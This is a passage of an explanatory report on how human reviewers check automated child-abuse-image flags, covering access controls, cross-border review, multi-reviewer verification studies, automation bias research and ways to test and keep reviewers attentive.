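Cropping can keep relatives, documents and the rest of a bedroom out of view, but it may also remove the hospital bed or bathtub that would explain why a child is undressed. Low-resolution copies, like the visual derivatives in Apple's plan, make it harder to read a bank card in the background, but also to judge someone's age.

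A fixed display setting will be wrong for many files. It is better to start with a small blurred copy and let the reviewer ask for a sharper image, colour or the full frame when the decision depends on it. The provider can record these requests and see how often reviewers decide from the blurred copy alone.

### Controlling who opens the file

Hiding the account name makes it harder for a reviewer to recognise a neighbour, look up a celebrity or contact the person afterwards. It may also reduce prejudice against people with foreign names. It works better for pictures than for text, because text can contain names. Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said users were too willing to share their real names and other private details. A reviewer judging suspected grooming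 may need to know the two people's ages and earlier contact, but the system can supply those without their names.

Access logs record who opened which file and when. They don't stop the first intrusion, and at Ring even a person's report of suspicious viewing was dismissed. Logs are much easier to check when staff have narrow jobs. Every file a match reviewer opens should correspond to a match in that reviewer's queue, so software can flag any exception without a definition of normal viewing. Logs still can't show whether someone photographed the screen.

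Some sites try to stop reviewers from copying what they see. Some of the TikTok reviewers in Tunis worked in a room with restricted access, and the El Paso site banned paper and dismissed moderators caught with a phone. Remote work during the pandemic weakened these protections. Seventy per cent of Teleperformance's staff worked from home in 2021, and one former moderator told Forbes that anyone at home could have recorded the screen with a phone.

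Workplace secrecy can also protect the company. Sama had cameras throughout its offices, banned personal phones and made workers sign broad non-disclosure agreements, and the workers said that anyone who asked questions risked dismissal. The phone ban protects the people in the footage, but an agreement that deters workers from telling a regulator about the footage does not. A provider could keep the phone ban and add an exception to the agreement for reports to regulators.

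Two-person approval can mean that a second reviewer must agree before the provider reports a user. In the invented example of a billion uploads, the first reviewer wrongly confirmed 50 of the 1,000 innocent files. If a second reviewer checked only the confirmed files and made mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, two or three innocent files would remain:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5

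The extra check would expose only 50 innocent files to a second person, so the added loss of privacy seems small. But a second person would also have to view 9,800 true matches, and the number of true matches wrongly dismissed would rise from 200 to 396. The check would also catch fewer mistakes than this calculation suggests, because two people who see the same picture without its background will often make the same mistake. A second reviewer who knows the first one's verdict may simply agree with it.

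Searching the rest of an account exposes far more than opening the matched file. It should also happen less often, so requiring a colleague's approval for each search would take less staff time than requiring it for every matched file. The colleague could ask what the search is meant to establish and limit it accordingly, for instance to messages sent on the day of the photo.

Deletion periods stop old files from accumulating and limit what a leak can expose. The former moderator from Boise had the impression that nobody ever deleted much from TikTok's spreadsheet. But if Google had deleted Mark's photos after 90 days, the reviewer of his second appeal would have had nothing to re-examine. A provider could keep a file, under tighter control, while an appeal is still possible, if the law allows it.

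### Review in another country

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and letting someone in Nairobi open a file on a European server generally counts as a transfer. The simplest legal basis is a decision by the European Commission that a country protects data adequately. Kenya has no such decision, and talks with the EU about one began only in May 2024. Companies can rely on contracts instead. Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the Swedish data protection authority, told the newspapers that if Meta is responsible for the data, its subcontractors abroad must give it the same protection.

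A contract with an outsourcing firm doesn't stop the local police from demanding what its reviewers can see. Some of the transcripts that Sama's workers read were about protests. A government that wanted to know who was discussing a demonstration could pressure a local contractor and its staff, who are more vulnerable to the local police than a company in California is. A picture may also be legal where the user lives but criminal where the reviewer works, for example if it shows a gay couple. Hiding names and keeping files on a remote server would limit what the police could get from the reviewer, but they could still demand the information from the provider.

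A reviewer's language skills matter a great deal when the innocent explanation for a picture is in a message next to it, but hardly at all when the reviewer only has to decide whether the picture matches a listed one. A reviewer who can't read Hungarian has to rely on a machine translation, which may turn a joke between two teenagers into a threat. Knowledge of local customs matters even when there is no text, because a photo of a naked toddler on a beach is ordinary in some countries and alarming in others.

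However, a reviewer who shares the user's background is more likely to know the people involved. One of Sama's moderators, whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, saw friends' faces within weeks of starting. A large provider can reduce this risk by sending the file to someone who speaks the user's language but lives elsewhere, and by letting reviewers hand back a case when they recognise someone. For a language with only a few reviewers, it may have to choose between someone who misunderstands the messages and someone who may know the user.

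## How accurately people judge flagged images

Limiting what reviewers can open protects users' privacy but does not ensure that their decisions are correct. Accuracy matters most among the hotline and police staff who decide which files go on a hash list, because every company that uses the list repeats their mistakes.

### One, two or three reviewers

In single verification, one person decides whether a file goes on the list. Double and triple verification require two or three people to agree. In blind checking, later reviewers cannot see how earlier ones voted, so each vote is an independent opinion. In non-blind checking they can, which lets them benefit from what a colleague noticed, but a tired reviewer may simply agree.

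Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated*, interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations, including INTERPOL, the Dutch National Police and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). NCMEC did not respond to their invitation. Five of the seven organisations run hash databases, which the researchers describe without naming them:

| Organisation | Reviewers who must agree | Type of check | Files in the database |
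|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | Blind | 2 to 10 million |
| B | No fixed number | Unknown | 2 to 10 million |
| C | Three | Non-blind | Under 500,000 |
| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the file | Either | 2 to 10 million |
| E | Two (formerly three) | Non-blind | Over 10 million |

An entry in D's database may therefore depend on one person's judgement, although D requires several reviews of ambiguous material, particularly when it shows children aged 14 or over. C avoids most of the difficult cases by listing only severe abuse of real children under 13.

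Of the 14 experts, seven favoured double verification and seven favoured triple. Supporters of a third reviewer mentioned legal consequences and accidents, such as clicking on the wrong picture. Opponents pointed out that each extra check exposes another person to the material and takes time away from files that nobody has seen yet. Organisation E dropped its third reviewer after finding in an internal evaluation that the extra check added little.

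### The Dutch police experiment

In May 2025, two reviewers from the Dutch National Police examined 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already classified. They labelled each file as CSAM, animal pornography or "other". They could not see earlier votes for the first 1,000 files, but could open a tab showing those votes for the remaining 1,031.

The table uses the detailed counts for the two phases from *Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), the thesis on which the paper is based. The totals are higher than 2,031 because the police system lists near-duplicates separately.

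| | Earlier votes hidden | Earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the results | 1,140 | 1,373 |
| Files on which the two reviewers agreed | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Files that at least one reviewer called "other" | 224 | 116 |
| Share of those that both called "other" | 47% | 66% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Most of the files were CSAM, so two people who gave out the same labels at random would still have agreed on about 68% of the files in the blind phase. Kappa is the share of the remaining 32% on which they agreed:

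(0.894 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679) = 0.67

The bottom row matters most to someone with an innocent picture, because files labeled "other" are kept off the list of CSAM. The two reviewers, working blind, agreed on fewer than half of the files that either of them labeled "other".

Seeing earlier votes probably changed some judgements. One reviewer reported checking the others' answers in some doubtful cases, and both were more willing to follow colleagues they knew and trusted. But in 76 of the 1,373 files in the second phase, both rejected the first vote, which they could see.

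The experiment cannot show how many judgements changed, because each phase used different files. One reviewer labelled 15% of the files "other" in the blind phase and 7% in the second. The visible votes may have influenced the reviewer, or the second batch may have contained clearer files. Rottier and her colleagues advise caution about the rise in agreement.

The experiment also cannot show whether visible votes made the reviewers more accurate. Its only standard of truth is three matching votes, so it cannot detect a mistake that all three reviewers made. In the second phase, 116 files (8.4%) did not get three matching votes. Rottier and colleagues at one point discuss this as if it were a false positive rate, but some of these files may be real CSAM that one reviewer wrongly dismissed.

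The researchers also conclude that videos are easier to classify than images, since kappa in the blind phase was 0.812 for videos and 0.601 for images. But the thesis's counts suggest that videos scored higher because many were animal pornography, which the reviewers recognised easily. When the choice was between CSAM and "other", the reviewers agreed on 89% of both videos and images.

Afterwards the two reviewers spent two hours discussing 49 files on which they had disagreed. They had disagreed most often because one of them recognised a picture as part of a known series. Under Dutch case law, a harmless-looking picture can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series that includes explicit abuse. If such a picture is added to a list that providers use, a company's reviewer may see only a clothed child and mistake a correct match for an error.

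The reviewers disagreed about the age of the person pictured, whether a pose was sexual, and whether a caption could make a neutral picture illegal. One said they had reviewed 120,000 images the day before, which is about four a second over an eight-hour day, and had probably missed something.

The study shows that trained people who do this work every day disagree about a substantial minority of files. It cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a provider's review queue, because it used only two reviewers, one country's law and files that a police employee had chosen for variety.

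### The audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC adds a file to its list only after three reviews, according to its *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). In 2023 it asked Concentrix, an outsourcing company, to check the whole list, the first audit of its kind. Nine Concentrix moderators reviewed all 538,922 images and videos, and each file received two separate reviews. Concentrix (2024) reported the results in a letter to NCMEC.

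The moderators raised objections to 59 files, or about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the federal definition of child pornography, and five more were cartoons or anime outside that definition. Two videos would not play, and in two other files the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

This is strong evidence that the list contains very few plainly harmless pictures, but weaker evidence about borderline ones, because the audit was not blind. The moderators knew that NCMEC had judged every file illegal, and their task was to agree or disagree. They also used NCMEC's review system and protocols.

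The moderators also worked quickly. The audit lasted eight weeks, and they spent 40% to 65% of their working time reviewing. If all nine worked 40-hour weeks throughout, each review took about four to six seconds on average, although 60% of the files were videos. That may be long enough to recognise the rape of a small child, but it leaves little time to judge whether someone is 17 or 19.

Age was the second most common source of dispute in the Dutch discussion, but only two of the more than half a million files in the audit raised an unresolved question about it. NCMEC's three reviews may have kept most doubtful cases off the list. The moderators may also have accepted NCMEC's judgment when they were unsure. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

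There is less evidence for other lists. At the IWF, assessors grade every file and a quality assurance team reviews their assessments, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. The team has five people. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* says the team intentionally answers to a different director from the rest of the hotline, which should make it easier to criticise colleagues. But the IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, so to recheck them all, each member of the team would have to review more than 63,000 files.

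Four outside inspectors, led by the retired High Court judge Sir Mark Hedley, checked hashed images at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) for consistency. The IWF's *Hotline audit* quotes their praise for the organisation's professionalism but gives no error rate.

The NCMEC audit tested the entries on a list, not the matches that companies make with it. One of the 50 rejected files could have been saved by thousands of people or by nobody. Even if every entry on the list is correct, a perceptual hash can still wrongly match two different pictures, and a correctly matched file can still belong to someone with an innocent reason for having it.

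### Reviewers who see the flag first

A provider's reviewer knows that software has already flagged every file in the queue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias can lead people to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. A match reviewer mainly risks the second error.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, tested how well 1,339 Greek teachers corrected a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list of which answers were right, and a deliberately wrong grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. When the work deserved 8, teachers who were told a colleague had graded it ended up 1.4 points away from the right grade on average. Those who were told an AI had graded it were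 22% further away, after adjusting for differences between the groups. When the work deserved 2, the supposed source of the grade made no measurable difference.

This result is worrying because a false CSAM flag is also an error on the harsh side. But a reviewer who clears a real abuser may leave a child in danger, whereas a teacher risks little by correcting a grade. Fear of making that mistake gives reviewers a reason to accept a flag even if they don't especially trust the software.

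In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany, not recruited as experts, to find illegal posts in a feed and choose the law each one broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason. Another saw arguments for and against choosing each of several laws. The researchers made the AI wrong about one of the two illegal posts.

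*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included several kinds of mistake. The table shows how often people in the two experiments answered correctly.

| Task | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing a law, with one correct AI suggestion | 86.7% |
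| Choosing a law, with one wrong AI suggestion | 46% |
| Choosing a law, with arguments that favoured the wrong answer | 74% |
| Spotting a misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Spotting a figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Spotting a figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

People usually noticed mistakes that were visible on the screen, but they much less often noticed mistakes they could find only by applying a rule. Content review probably follows the same pattern. A reviewer can easily see that a chessboard doesn't belong in a queue of suspected CSAM, but can recognize a medical photo as a mistake only by considering what makes a picture of a naked child illegal.

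Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant typing in the correct figure. They left more mistakes in place but made fewer unnecessary changes, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A provider that asks for a written reason when a reviewer clears a file, but only a click to confirm one, may get the same effect. Requiring equal effort for both would be fairer. Participants in the study who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference.

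These participants were not professional moderators, and expertise may help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their real work. The Greek teachers are a reason not to rely too heavily on expertise, since they knew how to grade and could see which answers were right.

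There is less research on working moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators on 2,400 posts and mainly found that structured explanations made them faster. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions.

Facial recognition is a closer parallel to hash matching, because its software also picks out pictures that look alike and a person has to tell them apart. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises an experiment in which professional examiners compared a photo with the eight most similar passport pictures from a collection of more than a million. They correctly detected the match about 70% of the time. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that how well people catch false positives also depends on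 the algorithm and its security setting. One likely reason is that a stricter system removes the mistakes that are easy to spot before reviewers see them.

### Judging the age of teenagers

Age is often the hardest thing to judge from a picture. Small children are easy to recognize, but a 17-year-old can look 20, and the law treats pictures of the two very differently. The Dutch reviewers used teeth, skin and body proportions as clues, and found the task harder when the resolution was low or the person looked Asian. Reviewers may therefore make more mistakes about people from ethnic groups they are less used to seeing.

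When the Dutch reviewers were in doubt, they sometimes chose "other" even if they suspected that the person was under 18. The New York Times reported in 2022 that moderators at Facebook's contractors were similarly told to treat people of doubtful age as adults. This protects adults who share lawful pictures of themselves, but it leaves some pictures of abused teenagers unreported.

The instruction makes more sense for a new picture than for a match with a listed one. Police have identified more than 27,400 of the children in known abuse material, according to NCMEC, so they know the age of the person in some listed pictures. A reviewer who dismisses such a match because the girl looks 19 is making a mistake. A note on the list entry that police have confirmed the victim's age would help the reviewer without revealing anything more about the user.

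### When almost every flag is correct

A reviewer who has seen 999 correct flags in a row has little reason to doubt the next one, and confirming it without much thought will almost always be right. The table compares two reviewers who each receive 100,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong. As in the earlier invented example, the careful reviewer clears 95% of innocent files and wrongly dismisses 2% of true matches.

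| | Judges every file | Confirms everything |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent files cleared | 95 | 0 |
| True matches wrongly dismissed | 1,998 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 98.0% | 99.9% |

The careful reviewer makes about twenty times as many mistakes as one who confirms matches without looking. Only about one in 22 of the files the careful reviewer clears is innocent, so a careful reviewer who finds out how their decisions turned out will come to doubt themselves. A manager who ranks staff by overall accuracy, or by how often they agree with the software, will reward the person who doesn't look. The provider needs to measure wrongly confirmed files and wrongly dismissed matches separately.

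A reviewer who has seen 999 correct flags will still recognise a wrongly flagged picture of a chessboard, provided they look at it. They are more likely to misjudge a picture that needs some thought.

The experiments probably make reviewers look more alert than they would be in a real queue, because the AI made mistakes so often. In Beck's experiment, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, and in Sekwenz's, the AI was wrong about half of the illegal posts. By comparison, Google's reviewers rejected about one flag in 180 in the EU in 2024. Beck's team also started people with either three correct or three incorrect suggestions, which made no difference to their later work, but three is far too few to imitate a run of 999 correct ones.

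### Remedies and their cost in privacy

A provider can add files whose correct answers it already knows to the review queue as tests. If one flag in 1,000 is wrong and the provider adds ten harmless test files for every 1,000 flags, a reviewer would see a wrong flag about once in 90 files, which gives them a reason to keep looking. The provider can also use the test files to estimate what share of wrong flags its reviewers catch. If the true share is 95%, 300 test files would give an estimate accurate to within about two and a half percentage points.

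*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them. If Meta published similar results for its own reviewers, outsiders could better assess its claim that software makes fewer mistakes than staff.

A provider can test reviewers without using users' private pictures by taking beach scenes and chessboards from volunteers or public collections. Testing them on pictures like the two fathers' medical photos is harder. Real false positives from earlier cases would be the most realistic test files, but reusing them would show a family's private picture to more reviewers. A provider could instead ask doctors for teaching images that patients have agreed to share, if the law allows that use. It should not add known CSAM to the queue to check whether reviewers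 confirm it, because the queue already contains plenty and each extra viewing intrudes on the child again.

Every second review means another viewing, so a provider can limit viewings by sending only difficult files to a second person. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and Chiang (2024) describe a system they built for online communities that predicts which cases moderators would disagree about and sends those to a panel. Rottier and her colleagues suggest letting reviewers pass on files they are unsure about. That would not catch mistakes reviewers make confidently, so a provider should also send a small random sample to a second person.

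Blind second review reduces privacy more than it first appears to. If the second reviewer sees only files that the first one confirmed, they know the first verdict even when the screen doesn't show it. To hide that verdict, the provider has to mix in files that the first reviewer cleared. In the earlier example, most of those files are innocent. Planted test files can partly hide the verdict without exposing any more users.

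Hiding the software's opinion from reviewers requires no extra viewing. In ten fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on an AI that showed them its verdict and confidence, but not on one that gave them only search results and evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on 122 difficult questions, where people who saw the AI's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not.

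A match reviewer could therefore judge the picture before seeing how close the match was or which category of abuse the list gave it. The software could then show both, and the reviewer could look again if their judgment conflicted with either. Hiding this information permanently would be a mistake, because an exact match with a picture of an identified child is better evidence than a reviewer's guess about age.

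The provider cannot easily hide from reviewers that a file was flagged, because they know why files are in the queue. It could mix in random unflagged files, but if these made up half the queue, reviewers would open one unsuspected private file for every flagged one. That loss of privacy would far outweigh the benefit of more attentive reviewers.

Simply warning reviewers that the AI could be wrong is much cheaper. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received such a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. Participants who noticed some errors may still have missed others, and a warning may become less effective after months of correct flags. A provider can renew it by showing reviewers the planted mistakes they missed.
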